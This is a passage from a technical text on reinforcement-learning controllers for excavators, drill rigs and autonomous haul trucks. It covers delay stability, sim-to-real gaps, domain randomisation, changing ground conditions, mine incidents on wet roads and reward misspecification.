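The gain K is measured per second. With K = 8, a bucket 10 centimetres from its target receives a command of 80 centimetres per second. A cylinder that turns a speed command into a steadily changing position is called an integrating actuator. If every command takes effect τ seconds late, the loop is stable only while

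Kτ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

In any steady oscillation, position lags a quarter of a cycle behind speed. If the delay adds another quarter, each correction arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the swing instead of opposing it. For this controller, that happens when the delay equals π/(2K), and any longer delay makes the swings grow.

With a 50-millisecond delay, Kτ (the controller's gain multiplied by the delay) is 0.4, and the bucket settles with almost no overshoot. With a 300-millisecond delay, Kτ is 2.4. For its first 300 milliseconds of movement, the bucket follows commands that the controller calculated before the bucket had moved, and it travels 24 centimetres. It overshoots the target by about 19 centimetres, almost twice the original error, before turning back. The later swings grow until the hydraulics reach their maximum speed.

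A policy trained on a simulated machine with a 50-millisecond delay can learn the equivalent of K = 8, because fast corrections score well there. The same policy could make a slower boom swing back and forth. Real delays can be longer still. *Reinforcement Learning-based Virtual Fixtures for Teleoperation of Hydraulic Construction Machine* (2023) reports a measured total system delay of 550 milliseconds. At that delay, K has to stay below about 2.9, and restoring the simulated machine's Kτ of 0.4 would require a gain of 0.73, which makes the response 11 times slower.

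Lowering the gain makes dead zones a bigger problem. If the valve ignores commands below 2 centimetres per second, the bucket stops within 2.5 millimetres of its target at a gain of 8, but may stop almost 3 centimetres short at 0.73. A simulator that includes the delay but omits the dead zone would therefore favour a policy that stops short on the real machine.

Learned controllers can tolerate more or less delay than conventional ones, depending on the system they control. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, compared the delay margins of four learning methods and a conventional optimal controller. The delay margin is the extra delay a controller can take before becoming unstable. The conventional controller had the largest margin on a simulated chemical reactor (1.70 seconds, against 0.70 to 1.61 for the learned ones) and on an underwater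 vehicle. It had the smallest on two masses joined by a spring, at 0.17 seconds against 0.25 to 0.52.

In all three cases, the controller with the fastest initial response had the smallest delay margin, which fits the formula above. None of the systems was a heavy machine. The learned controllers also came from the best of five training runs, so a typical run might have done worse.

### Excavator policies in simulation and on real machines

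Grütter and colleagues trained a policy to lift boulders with an ordinary digging bucket, then tested it on a Menzi Muck M545, a 12-ton walking excavator. The policy receives joint measurements and 20 laser points on the rock, and it outputs a speed for each joint. Their simulator did not model the hydraulics. On the real machine, conventional controllers convert the requested speeds into valve commands. To prepare the policy for slow responses, they gave each simulated attempt a random delay of up to 1.2 seconds. The simulator used a formula to calculate the soil's resistance to the bucket, and its rocks were modeled on 3D scans of 50 real ones.

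The tests on the real excavator consisted of 40 trials, ten for each combination of rock size and soil. An operator with about 300 hours of experience did the same tasks.

| Rock and soil | Policy in simulation | Policy on the real excavator | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rock, soft soil | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Large rock, soft soil | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Small rock, hard soil | 94% | 50% | 80% |
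| Large rock, hard soil | 88% | 60% | 70% |

The policy succeeded in 70% of the real trials and the operator in 83%, a difference of about five trials in 40, which could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the policy's drop from simulation to reality in hard soil, where it succeeded in 11 of 20 real trials and the simulator predicted about 18. The comparison is not exact, because the large rocks were 0.8 to 1.0 metres across in simulation and about 0.7 metres in the field.

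Most of the failures came from perception. When a small rock disappeared behind the bucket, the vision software lost track of it, whereas the operator remembered where it was. The simulator modelled the bucket blocking the laser, but it also labelled every laser point with the object it had hit, so there was never any doubt about which points belonged to the rock. In soft soil, the bucket sometimes filled up and the rock fell out during lifting, which the resistance formula did not capture. The simulator also modelled the swing of the upper body too crudely, and poor alignment sometimes trapped large rocks against the side of the bucket.

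The obstacle-removal policy's performance dropped much less on a real machine. Its developers trained it in a particle simulator and ran it on the 12-ton Hitachi ZX120 without further training. They tested three independently trained versions on I-shaped and L-shaped steel obstacles in unlevelled ground. More than 90% of the real attempts succeeded, about the same as in simulation. The policy also worked in a demonstration in the rain.

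Two features of the design may explain the better result, although the tasks are too different for a firm comparison. A conventional program plans the bucket's path, so errors in the simulated hydraulics have less influence. The policy also gets up to eight scoops, with a new view of the ground between them while the bucket is out of the way, whereas Grütter and colleagues' policy had to succeed within 29 seconds.

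The policy cannot detect an obstacle falling out of the bucket mid-scoop, so the program moves the bucket carefully through 41 waypoints. As a result, the machine took about 230 seconds to remove an obstacle, compared with about 100 for a licensed operator. Because of safety limits on size and weight, the researchers tested the real machine only on steel shapes. They tried logs and rocks only in a second simulator that modeled soil more accurately.

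Molaei and colleagues tested their rock-capture policy only in simulation, on a model of the 66-tonne CAT 365. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts under training conditions, eight of ten with new rock shapes and seven of ten in sand instead of the cohesive dirt used in training. The researchers conclude that the policy is not sensitive to the material, but ten attempts per condition are too few to rule out a substantial drop in the success rate. Two people using a keyboard succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts in the same simulator, but their result is a poor guide to what a skilled operator could do in a cab.

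The simulated CAT 365 carried out each speed command instantly, and the policy always received the exact position of the rock's centre of mass. On a real excavator, commands would take time to carry out and the rock's position would be known only approximately. The 90% success rate is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can solve the simulated task, but it does not predict performance on a building site. Molaei and colleagues list hydraulics, delays and sensor noise among the things to add before deployment.

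### Drilling agents tested in simulation

Many directional wells use a mud motor, which is powered by drilling fluid, with a slight bend just above the bit. When the rig rotates the whole drill string, the hole continues roughly straight. When the string stops rotating and only the motor turns the bit, which drillers call sliding, the hole curves in the direction of the bend. Researchers have used deep reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose between rotating and sliding. The agent receives the planned path and the depth and inclination at each survey point, and its reward favours reaching the target while staying close to the plan.

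The simulator models layers of rock, each with its own effect on how sharply the hole turns. After thousands of practice wells, the agent could reach its target in the simulator. The simulator holds the other properties of the drilling system constant or handles them automatically. In a real well, however, friction can keep weight from reaching the bit during sliding, and a worn motor may turn the hole less sharply.

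The agent can use survey readings to correct some of this error, but only within the limits of the equipment. Suppose the plan calls for a curve of 2.5 degrees every 30 metres. If sliding produces 3 degrees in the simulator, the agent can follow the plan by sliding for five-sixths of the distance. If sliding produces only 2 degrees in the real rock, the well will curve less than planned even if the agent slides all the way.

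Other agents have steered a simulated rotary steerable system, a tool that changes direction while the whole drill string keeps turning. They controlled the path by adjusting weight on bit and rotation speed. They steered satisfactorily on a J-shaped well but imprecisely on S-shaped and more complicated ones, so they had trouble with new well shapes even within the simulator. Training also went badly when the inputs included the direction the tool was facing and the sharpness of the bend, which a human directional driller would watch. The results for both types of agent come only from simulation.

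A rock-drilling jumbo, used in mines and tunnels, has a jointed boom that must line the drill up with each planned hole. Yan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Drill Boom Hole-Seeking Control via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to move all eight joints of such a boom at once. In simulation, the policy positioned the drill to within about 4 millimetres at the start of the hole and 6 millimetres at the far end, about 3 metres deeper.

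These errors are small partly because the simulated joints move exactly as commanded. Each step adds the commanded speed multiplied by 0.1 seconds to the joint's position. The simulated boom responds without delay, does not bend under its own weight and carries no load from the drill. Most of the joints can turn at up to 0.08 radians per second. If a joint turning at that speed stopped 0.3 seconds late, the end of a boom reaching 5 metres beyond it would travel an extra 12 centimetres. The policy could correct this afterwards, but the correction would take time and might overshoot again.

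Yan and colleagues estimate that moving the joints one after another takes 5.7 times as many steps as moving them together. The estimate assumes that each joint can move as fast with the others as it does alone. On a hydraulic boom, several cylinders may have to share the flow from one pump, so the real gain could be smaller. The researchers tested the policy only in simulation and left safety constraints on the joints for later work.

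### Actuator models fitted to real data

Engineers can narrow the gap by measuring how the real actuators respond and adding that response to the simulator. They send known commands to the machine, record its movement, and fit a model that predicts the movement from recent commands. The model needs a command history at least as long as the delay between a command and the resulting movement. For the construction machine with the 550-millisecond delay, researchers recorded an hour of data per joint at 20 readings a second, while the commands rose and fell in waves of varying speed.

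In *Task Space Control of Hydraulic Construction Machines using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers sent the same sequence of commands to a real Brokk 170, a remote-controlled demolition machine, and to a simulation with a fitted actuator model. The two drifted apart as errors accumulated, but the researchers judged the difference reasonably small. Replaying commands is a hard test of a simulator because nothing corrects the drift. A constant speed error of 1 centimetre per second produces a position error of 10 centimetres after 10 seconds. A policy that measures its position can correct much of this drift. The researchers then ran their trained policy on the real machine.

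Fitted models also work for faster movements. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) fitted a small neural network to data from a real skid-steer loader, a compact machine that turns by driving the wheels on each side at different speeds. It used a fitted model because hydraulic delays take a lot of work to model from first principles and differ between machines. The simulated wheel speeds closely matched those in recordings of the real loader driving on all four wheels and balancing.

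In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an actuator model from hydraulic equations and found that it had advantages over neural networks when data were limited. The equations already contain some of the structure that a network would have to learn from recordings. The model calculates the forces at all 12 joints in under a microsecond, so it barely slows training. A policy trained with it walked stably on a four-legged robot weighing more than 300 kilograms.

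Each fitted model describes a particular machine in its condition at the time of the recordings. On the machine with the 550-millisecond delay, the researchers moved one joint at a time to reduce the risk of collisions. They had found little interaction between the joints, and warn that a machine with stronger interaction would need recordings of several joints moving together. A model fitted to recordings of a boom moving through air may also predict its response poorly when the bucket is pushing through rock. Engineers would have to check the model again after a pump replacement or years of wear.

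### Randomised simulation parameters

Designers can randomise the simulated machine in the same way as the sensor faults in the previous section. Each attempt then uses its own values for friction, soil weight, delay and other quantities, drawn from chosen ranges. If ξ stands for one such set of values and J(π, ξ) for the total reward that policy π earns with it, training maximises

the average of J(π, ξ) over the chosen ranges of ξ

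Robotics researchers call this domain randomisation. It favours policies that work across the whole range over those that exploit one exact setting.

The obstacle-removal study measured the benefit of randomisation by training some policies without part of it, then testing every policy in the fully randomised simulator. The version trained with full randomisation succeeded in 91% of attempts. Success fell to 77% when training left out randomised camera position and depth errors, to 69% when it left out variation in the obstacles, and to 61% when it left out variation in the soil. Policies trained with only minor factors randomised, such as the obstacle's starting position, succeeded in 33% of attempts.

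This test favours the complete version, which was trained on the same variations. The result on the real excavator is more convincing. Policies trained with only the minor factors randomised tended to dig repeatedly in much the same place, and succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts, compared with over 90% for the complete version.

Randomising delay works best if the policy can infer the delay. A fixed proportional controller that had to be stable at every delay up to 1.2 seconds would need a gain below 1.3, even on a machine that responded in 50 milliseconds. Grütter and colleagues instead gave their policy a history of swing commands and movements at least as long as the maximum delay, so it could compare the two and adjust its later commands. The next section covers responding to changes in the soil, which uses similar feedback.

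The main objection to randomisation, as with simulated sensor faults, is that it covers only the variations its designer thought of. Grütter and colleagues varied soil strength, friction, rock mass and delay, but their policy failed when the tracker lost the rock or when soil filled the bucket. Widening the ranges would not have helped, because none of them represented either condition. The obstacle-removal simulator likewise treats every object as rigid, so no friction value will make a simulated log crack. The researchers list breakable objects as future work.

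The obstacle-removal simulator represents soil as cubes 16 to 24 centimetres wide, which is unlike real soil. Even so, varying the cubes' weight produced simulated bucket paths that covered the range seen on the real excavator. An unmodelled effect may therefore do little harm if it changes the machine's movement in much the same way as something the designer did vary. Real trials are needed to find out which effects those are.

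Wider ranges also make the task harder to learn. In the obstacle-removal study, success stayed at about 30% or below when training used buried obstacles from the start and gradually widened the ranges. The version that exceeded 90% began with obstacles lying on a hard surface and added soil in stages.

### Fine-tuning on the real machine

Fine-tuning continues training the policy learned in simulation, using data from the real machine. It can correct errors that nobody anticipated, because the data include every real effect during the trials. Molaei and colleagues expect their policy to need fine-tuning but have not tried it. Neither of the policies that ran on real excavators depended on it, so these studies do not show how much it would improve success.

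Fine-tuning on a real 12-ton machine is risky because some of the actions the policy tries could damage the bucket or throw a rock. Engineers can restrict the policy to small changes, but it then learns more slowly and may never try the action that would fix the problem.

Confirming an improvement also takes many trials. By the usual statistical standard, engineers would need about 300 trials of each version to detect a rise in success from 70% to 80%. The obstacle-removal policy needed 230 seconds per task, so testing each version would take about 19 hours of digging, plus the time to bury the obstacle again between trials. With forty trials, as in the boulder study, engineers could detect a large improvement but would often miss one of 10 percentage points.

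## Rock, soil and road conditions that change during the work

Fine-tuning fits a policy to the machine and ground conditions during the trials, but the ground then changes, often within a single job. A drill bit passes from shale into hard sandstone, an excavator digs through loose fill into clay, or a water truck sprays a haul road to keep the dust down. Each change is a distribution shift that can make a previously good command a bad one, even if every sensor works and the simulator matched the machine.

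### Changes that sensors show and changes they miss

Sensors can detect some changes in the material. A pile changes shape with every scoop, and the laser scanner on Zhao and colleagues' excavator records the new shape before the next scoop. A policy may still dig badly in a pile steeper than any in its training data, but software can flag the unfamiliar shape, and designers can add steeper piles to the training data.

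Other shifts change what a command does without changing the readings. Let x be the readings and y the machine's response. A new pile shape changes P(x), the distribution of readings, while a new rock layer can change P(y | x), the response to expect from the same readings. *Exploration of Training Strategies for a Quantile Regression Deep Neural Network* (Ambrus, Pacis and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for models that predict rate of penetration (ROP), where the same inputs may produce different ROP values in two formations.

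Fluid pressure in the rock can change in the same hidden way. In the earlier managed pressure drilling example, the controller holds 476 bar at the bottom of the well, and formation fluid enters if the pressure there falls below 460 bar. If the bit reaches a layer whose fluid is at 480 bar, that fluid flows into the well (a kick) while the controller is still on target. Gauges in the well do not measure the pressure of fluid still inside the rock, so the first sign may be indirect, such as more fluid coming out of the well than the pumps put in.

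Bit wear and harder rock both reduce the rate of penetration (ROP), but they call for different responses. More weight on the bit may restore ROP in harder rock, but if the bit is worn, it may mostly add heat and further wear. A policy that receives only weight, rotation speed and ROP cannot tell the two conditions apart. Adding the distance drilled since the last bit change to its inputs would help.

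### Stick-slip in a harder layer

A simple model of stick-slip shows how the same command can be safe in one layer and damaging in the next. Treat the drill string as a torsion spring with a heavy bit assembly at the lower end, and suppose the motor at the top turns at a constant speed. Let φ be the angle by which the bit runs ahead of its steady rotation. For small deviations,

J φ″ + (c + s) φ′ + k φ = 0

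where φ′ is the deviation in speed, φ″ is the rate at which that speed changes, J is the bit assembly's moment of inertia and k is the stiffness of the string. The damping c comes from the drilling fluid and other resistance that increases with speed. The last quantity, s, is the slope of the friction torque at the bit: how much the torque changes when the bit turns slightly faster.

Friction torque at the bit often falls as speed rises, which makes s negative. If the bit speeds up a little, the rock resists it less and it speeds up further. If it slows down, the rock resists it more. This negative damping feeds the oscillation, and the size of the swings changes over time t in proportion to

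e^(−(c + s)t / 2J)

The swings therefore die out if c + s is positive and grow if it is negative.

With an illustrative damping of 50 newton-metre-seconds per radian, a soft layer with a slope of −30 gives a total of +20 and the oscillation dies out, while a harder layer with a slope of −80 gives a total of −30 and the oscillation grows. If J is 400 kilogram-metres squared and k is 500 newton-metres per radian, one swing takes about 5.6 seconds. Each swing is about 13% smaller than the last in the soft layer and 23% larger in the hard one, where the oscillation doubles about every 18 seconds until the bit stops. The motor keeps twisting the string until the torque breaks the bit free, and the bit then spins much faster than the motor.

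This is hard to predict while drilling is smooth, because two layers can require the same torque at the working speed and still have different slopes. Once the oscillation starts, surface torque rises and falls every five or six seconds. A policy with a short history of torque readings could detect that pattern, but one-minute averages would hide most of it.

If friction torque is proportional to weight on bit, its slope is too. Halving the weight in the hard layer changes the slope from −80 to −40, which brings the total back to +10. In the soft layer, the crew could have raised the weight by up to two-thirds before the total reached zero. A policy trained only in the soft layer could learn that such weights are harmless. Many rigs also have conventional motor controls that add damping by letting the speed at the top drop slightly as torque rises, so the weight limit depends on the rig as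 well as the rock.

### Testing prediction models on other wells

A model trained to predict rate of penetration (ROP) in one well may fail in the next, and the usual accuracy test can miss this. Developers often test on a random fifth of the readings and train on the rest, so about 96% of the test readings have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. At one reading a second and an ROP of 20 metres per hour, that neighbour is less than 6 millimetres away. A flexible model can therefore score well by reproducing the neighbour's value, but an undrilled well has no readings to copy.

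Holding out whole wells removes this advantage. Ambrus and colleagues warn that a model developed with a random split may do well on its own test data and poorly elsewhere. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) reports results for one type of learned model under both kinds of split. The model's R², the share of the variation it accounted for, was 0.821 when rows from the same port call could appear in both training and test data, but fell to 0.204 when the researchers kept each port call's rows together.

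The ports study supports the mechanism, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular ROP model would lose. *Leaky data in geoscience prediction* (2021), a blog post, suggests comparing the distributions of the input variables in the training data and in the data the model will be used on. This comparison gives some idea of how well the model will perform in use, but it cannot detect a rock layer that changes the ROP without changing the inputs.

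*Reference Dataset for Rate of Penetration Benchmarking* notes that the R² values reported for published rate of penetration (ROP) models are as high as 0.996, but that other researchers usually cannot check these claims because the data are rarely accessible. It provides a public dataset of nearly 200,000 samples from seven wells in Equinor's Volve field, with fixed test scenarios. *Field-Scale Generality of the Machine Learning Models* tunes ROP models on one well, then tests them on five other data sets without changing the chosen parameters.

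Ambrus and colleagues tested their neural network on complete sections of a branched well in the North Sea's Alvheim field. Each section was several kilometres long, and none was in the training data. The network uses the last 100 readings of weight on bit, rotation speed and torque to predict the rate of penetration (ROP) for the next 100 time steps, or about 100 seconds. Some versions also use pump pressure or flow. The researchers left out hole depth as a direct input to avoid overfitting. The average error was 27.3% for versions trained on data from matching formations and 28.7% for versions trained on nearby wells. At a true ROP of 20 metres per hour, both are errors of between 5 and 6 metres per hour.

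The formation-specific version also requires the crew to know where each formation begins, which is easier to establish after drilling than when the bit enters a new layer. The version trained on nearby wells does not require this and performed almost as well.

The network also estimates its uncertainty by predicting a range for the ROP. The true ROP should fall below the range 10% of the time and above it 10% of the time, so a well-calibrated range would contain 80% of the actual values. In the version trained on nearby wells, the range contained more than 99.6%. It rarely excludes the true value, which Ambrus and colleagues call robust, but it is much too wide. The ROP could change considerably in a new layer without leaving the range and triggering an alarm.

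### Steering a well through uncertain layers

Geosteering software has to infer where the rock layers are while the well moves through them. In *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making in Geosteering*, Muhammad, Alyaev and Bratvold (2023) trained an agent by deep Q-learning on two published synthetic scenarios. The agent did about as well as approximate dynamic programming, a conventional method that works out future decisions from an explicit model of the uncertainty. The trained agent takes milliseconds per decision and does not need such a model, but someone still has to build the simulated geology for training.

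Muhammad, Cheraghi and colleagues (2025), in *Geosteering Robot Powered by Multiple Probabilistic Interpretation and Artificial Intelligence*, combined reinforcement learning with a particle filter. A particle filter is a statistical method that maintains many candidate interpretations, called particles, each with a weight for how plausible it is. In geosteering, a particle might place the top of the reservoir two metres above the bit and sloping down by one degree. Each new measurement updates the weights:

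new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the measurement under that interpretation

Suppose two interpretations start with weights of 50% each. A gamma-ray reading, which measures the rock's natural radioactivity, is four times as likely under one as under the other, so the weights become 80% and 20%. A second reading like it makes them 94% and 6%. The learned policy then uses the most plausible interpretations to choose a steering command.

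The researchers ran their robot 1,000 times in a synthetic copy of the Geosteering World Cup, a contest for human experts. The median run kept 77.3% of the well in the reservoir, which placed it in the top 14% of the experts. Each decision took about four seconds, compared with the two minutes the contest allowed for drilling one stand of pipe. The best run beat every expert, but the median is a better guide to what a crew could expect, because the best of 1,000 attempts overstates typical performance.

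Djecta, Alyaev and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Well Placement* that the measurements in that test contained no noise, which also weakens the comparison. They describe the conditions as idealistic and the result as evidence that reinforcement learning works when the estimate of the geology is accurate. In a real well, an accurate estimate is often hard to get.

Djecta and colleagues tested a revised agent in StarSteer, a commercial geosteering program whose noise model differed from the one used in training. They judged predictions of the layer boundaries against an interpretation by experts at ROGII, the company behind StarSteer. The new agent was more accurate than the earlier design in most places, but its error occasionally spiked, at points where the geology changed rapidly. The earlier design was less accurate overall but more consistent.

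A particle filter can go wrong at such transitions because the weights always add up to 100%. If a fault has shifted the reservoir and no particle represents the shift, the filter still gives most of the weight to whichever wrong interpretation fits best. Djecta and colleagues' filter generates new particles from a reference set of changes in slope, so a change that is rare in that set will get few particles. The spread of the particles can provide a warning. At about 3,750 feet along the well, the predicted boundary was slightly off and the predictions spread out. A crew could respond to a wide spread by slowing down or taking over the steering, but this check would miss cases where the particles agree on a wrong answer.

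### Digging in soil of unknown strength

An excavator's camera can show that the surface is brown and wet, but not how hard the soil is half a metre down. Wagner, Soylemezoglu and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *In-Situ Soil-Property Estimation and Bayesian Mapping with a Simulated Compact Track Loader*, point out that soil varies with both location and depth, so surface measurements are not enough to plan a cut. Many simulators calculate the resistance with the fundamental equation of earthmoving:

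f = γd²wNγ + cdwNc + QNQ + adwNa

Here f is the force needed to push a flat blade of width w through the soil at depth d. γ is the soil's weight per cubic metre, c is its cohesion (how strongly it sticks together), a is its adhesion to the blade, and Q is the weight of loose soil already piled on top. The N factors depend on the angles and friction.

For example, suppose a bucket 1.2 metres wide cuts 20 centimetres deep in soil that weighs 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre, with Nγ = 1, Nc = 2 and the last two terms ignored. Cutting soft soil with a cohesion of 5 kilopascals takes about 3.3 kilonewtons, while cutting stiff clay with a cohesion of 50 kilopascals takes about 25 kilonewtons. A machine that can push with 15 kilonewtons would cut the soft soil easily but stall in the clay at the same depth. In the clay, it could cut no deeper than about 12 centimetres.

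Egli (2024), in *Learning-Based Excavator Automation*, a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, trained a policy to make this adjustment without measuring the soil beforehand. The training used reinforcement learning in a simulator based on the equation above, with widely randomised soil properties. The policy's task was to fill the bucket without stalling the machine or lifting it off the ground. It receives only the machine's measurements of its own state and outputs a speed for each joint, so it adjusts to the soil based on how the arm responds. Egli notes that the policy has to adjust during the dig because soil can vary even within one scoop.

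*Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation* (2024) extends a bucket-filling controller whose first version assumed flat ground. The extended version accounts for the terrain and stays above a maximum depth. The researchers tested it on a 12-ton excavator in a wide range of soils and used it with a planning system to dig a complete trench. They describe it as competitive with a professional operator. These tests are stronger evidence than a simulated result, although a comparison with only one operator is limited.

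The boulder-lifting policy from the previous section also adjusts to the soil. Grütter and colleagues observed that, without being programmed to do either, it dragged the bucket along the surface when torque was high on first contact with the soil and dug in more directly when torque was low. In hard soil, the bucket's horizontal path was about 40% longer. Adjusting the path did not make the whole task reliable, because most of the policy's failures came from perception.

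Adjusting during a scoop also cannot correct a poor choice of where to dig. Wagner and colleagues note that Egli's controller only partly filled the bucket in hard soil, even when the user started the dig at the arm's full reach. They instead map soil strength. A neural network that incorporates the earthmoving equation estimates the soil's properties and their uncertainty from the vehicle's movement and the force on its blade, and the software combines the estimates from successive passes. A planner could then choose soft soil further away over nearby clay. Earlier estimation methods needed three to eight full digging cycles in one place, which suits an excavator better than a bulldozer that covers a large area. Wagner and colleagues have tested the map only on a simulated track loader, where it correctly marked the areas that needed more force in early experiments.

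A simpler form of estimation has worked in the field. *Soil-Adaptive Autonomous Excavation*, by Yajima, Katsuma and colleagues, describes a system that estimates soil density from how much the soil expands when dug and searches for an efficient digging path with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates. It does not use a learned policy. In soft soil, the system was 27.7% more efficient than a baseline with fixed parameters, but this result does not show how it would perform in hard or mixed ground.

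### Driverless haul trucks on wet roads

The clearest record of harm from a change that software missed comes from mine roads. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a report funded by the US occupational safety institute NIOSH, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) found ten incidents in Western Australia in which autonomous trucks lost traction on wet roads. They used the regulator's summaries of incidents reported from January 2010 to May 2021. The summaries mention planned lanes and levels of braking but no learned component, so the incidents are best treated as evidence about conventional automation that had no information about the road surface.

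In February 2016, a truck approaching an excavator slid on a road that a water truck had just sprayed. It left its lane, corrected its path and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres. It then crossed the edge again, which triggered a stop. The truck braked heavily, slid about another 20 metres and came to rest about 4 metres outside the lane.

In July 2017, an empty truck was descending a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 kilometres per hour when its rear wheels lost traction. Automatic braking slowed it to 9 kilometres per hour within its lane. The truck then left its programmed path, which triggered critical braking, and slid into the earth bank at the roadside. The initial investigation indicated that someone had overwatered the ramp, and the truck's data showed that it had operated as designed.

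A short calculation shows why a braking response designed for dry roads can fail. On a downhill slope of angle θ, the stopping distance from speed v is about

v² / [2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)]

where μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road. At 47 kilometres per hour on a 7-degree slope, a dry road with μ = 0.6 gives 18 metres. A wet road with μ = 0.2 gives 113 metres. If μ falls below about 0.12, the truck cannot stop on the slope at all. Hard braking also uses up grip that the tyres need for steering, so an emergency stop triggered by leaving the lane can carry the truck further out of it.

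The most serious slide by a single truck happened in May 2018. The truck was coming down a waste ramp when it slid, rotated about 90 degrees and rolled onto the side of its cab. According to the regulator's summary, it rolled because it slid from a wet surface onto a dry one. Presumably, the tyres gripped again while the truck was moving sideways. No other vehicle was nearby.

On 16 March 2019, an empty truck lost traction after heavy rain, left its lane and hit a loaded one. The date and details match a collision at Jimblebar, an iron ore mine that BHP runs with a fully autonomous truck fleet. In AMSJ's *Autonomous mining trucks collide at Jimblebar*, a BHP spokesperson says rain had degraded the road surface. *BHP blames heavy rains autonomous trucks crash* gives the speeds as about 14 kilometres per hour for the empty truck and 27 for the loaded one, and reports no injuries. Both speeds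 were already low, so a modest speed limit in wet weather might not have prevented the collision. In February 2020, again after rain, an autonomous truck rear-ended another on a ramp.

Wet-road traction losses made up 27% of autonomous truck incidents at Jimblebar, according to an analysis that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite. Drivers at the mine had warned each other about slippery stretches, but the driverless trucks relied on traction controls and on people to enter speed limits there. Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not know whether autonomous trucks lose traction more often than trucks with drivers, though they think an alert, experienced driver would probably notice the wet surface and slow down. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) found that road conditions were the most common hazard for driverless trucks at a Western Australian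 mine, while driver awareness was the most common for trucks with drivers.

When people set speed zones from a control room, they need to know the current road conditions. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports the regulator's position that control room operators must be competent and that verifying local conditions is critical. An operator who does not know that a ramp is wet will not know to lower its speed limit. A learned driving policy would have the same problem without data on the road surface. Wheel slip provides some, but only after the truck has started to lose grip. Rain gauges and the water truck's position could give earlier warning, and simple rules could use both.

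### Adapting during the work

Online adaptation changes a controller's estimates or its policy while the machine is working. Egli's policy responds to the soil but has fixed weights, so it can only use responses it learned in the simulator. Wagner and colleagues' map updates an estimate of the soil, which a separate planner could use. Some systems change the neural network's weights. Djecta and colleagues' algorithm allows this, but they tested a fixed policy and left retraining during drilling to future work.

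Further training can help a model handle conditions that its original training did not cover. Researchers adapted a wheel loader's neural network from medium-coarse gravel to larger stones, and bucket fill improved by 5% to 10% after 40 loadings. Other researchers pre-trained models of rate of penetration (ROP) on simulated and real wells, then retrained them on part of the data from a different well. In four of five test cases, the retrained model had a smaller error than either a newly trained model or the original.

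Forty loadings are affordable on a gravel pile. They are too many if the first wrong command can roll a truck over. The basic trade-off appears in the simplest adaptive rule, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (measurement − old estimate)

With α = 0.1, the estimate takes 22 measurements to reflect 90% of a sudden change. At one measurement a second, this takes 22 seconds, during which the stick-slip oscillation in the earlier example more than doubles. At one measurement per 30-second scoop, it takes 11 minutes. With α = 0.5, four measurements are enough, but the estimate also follows noise more closely. If the measurement errors are independent, the error they cause in the estimate is typically 58% as large as the error in a single measurement, compared with 23% when α is 0.1.

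An adaptive model can also adjust to faulty data. In the earlier example, the choke sensor drifts upward by half a bar an hour, so the true pressure slowly falls. Comparing a fixed hydraulic model with a gauge near the bit would reveal a growing mismatch. An adaptive model that recalculates friction to match the gauge would remove this mismatch, lowering its friction estimate from 15 bar to 10 after ten hours and to zero after thirty. By then, the well would have lost 15 bar of its 16-bar margin without triggering the mismatch alarm.

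The recalculated friction value can still reveal a problem, because friction should not disappear while fluid is flowing. If engineers set a lower limit of 10 bar on the estimate, the software can raise an alarm after ten hours, when the well has lost only 5 bar. This works for hand-written models with a few physical quantities, but meaningful limits are much harder to set on thousands of neural-network weights, none of which corresponds to friction. Engineers can instead keep an unadapted copy of the model for comparison, but the two models' outputs will also differ when the rock really has changed.

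Networks that keep training on recent data also risk forgetting what they learned earlier. Each update adjusts weights that the network also uses in other conditions, so weeks in soft ground can weaken what it learned about hard ground. Engineers usually address this by keeping older examples and mixing them into each update. Djecta and colleagues' training store held 50,000 examples. If a store of that size kept one reading a second and discarded the oldest, it would cover about 14 hours, so a brief kick from the previous week would be gone. Engineers can reserve space for rare events, but they have to decide in advance which events to keep.

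An adapting controller's actions also determine the data it learns from. Suppose a policy reduces weight on bit after a spell of stick-slip in a hard layer. When the bit returns to softer rock, the lower weight still gives smooth drilling, so the readings don't show that a higher weight would now be safe. The policy can learn this only by trying a higher weight, which carries little risk in soft rock but restarts the stick-slip if the bit is still in the hard layer.

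## Objectives that reward speed more than safety

A policy can do harm if its reward function favours a harmful action, even when it receives accurate readings, has trained in a good simulator and adapts to the ground. Training raises the policy's score on the reward function, so it serves the designers' intentions only as far as the function expresses them. Researchers call a mismatch between the function and those intentions "reward misspecification".

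The reward formula may omit something that matters, such as wear on the bit, or give it too little weight. It may also reward a proxy that the policy can satisfy without producing the intended result. Even a correct formula can produce a bad policy if severe losses are so rare that training hardly ever includes one.

### A choice between fast and slow drilling

Suppose that fast drilling makes 30 metres an hour with a 0.001 chance each hour of losing the drill string, and slow drilling makes 20 metres an hour with a 0.0001 chance. These numbers are illustrative. The reward is one point per metre, minus L points for a lost string, so the expected score per hour is

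fast: 30 − 0.001L

slow: 20 − 0.0001L

Slow drilling scores higher only if the loss L is more than 10/0.0009, or about 11,100 points. If the designers leave the loss out, fast drilling always scores higher. A penalty of 1,000 points is too small, even though the hourly reward for fast drilling is only 30, because fast drilling still scores 29 and slow drilling 19.9.

The hourly figures also make the risk look smaller than it is over a whole well. A 3,000-metre well takes 100 hours at the fast rate, with a 9.5% chance of losing the string, compared with 150 hours and a 1.5% chance at the slow rate.

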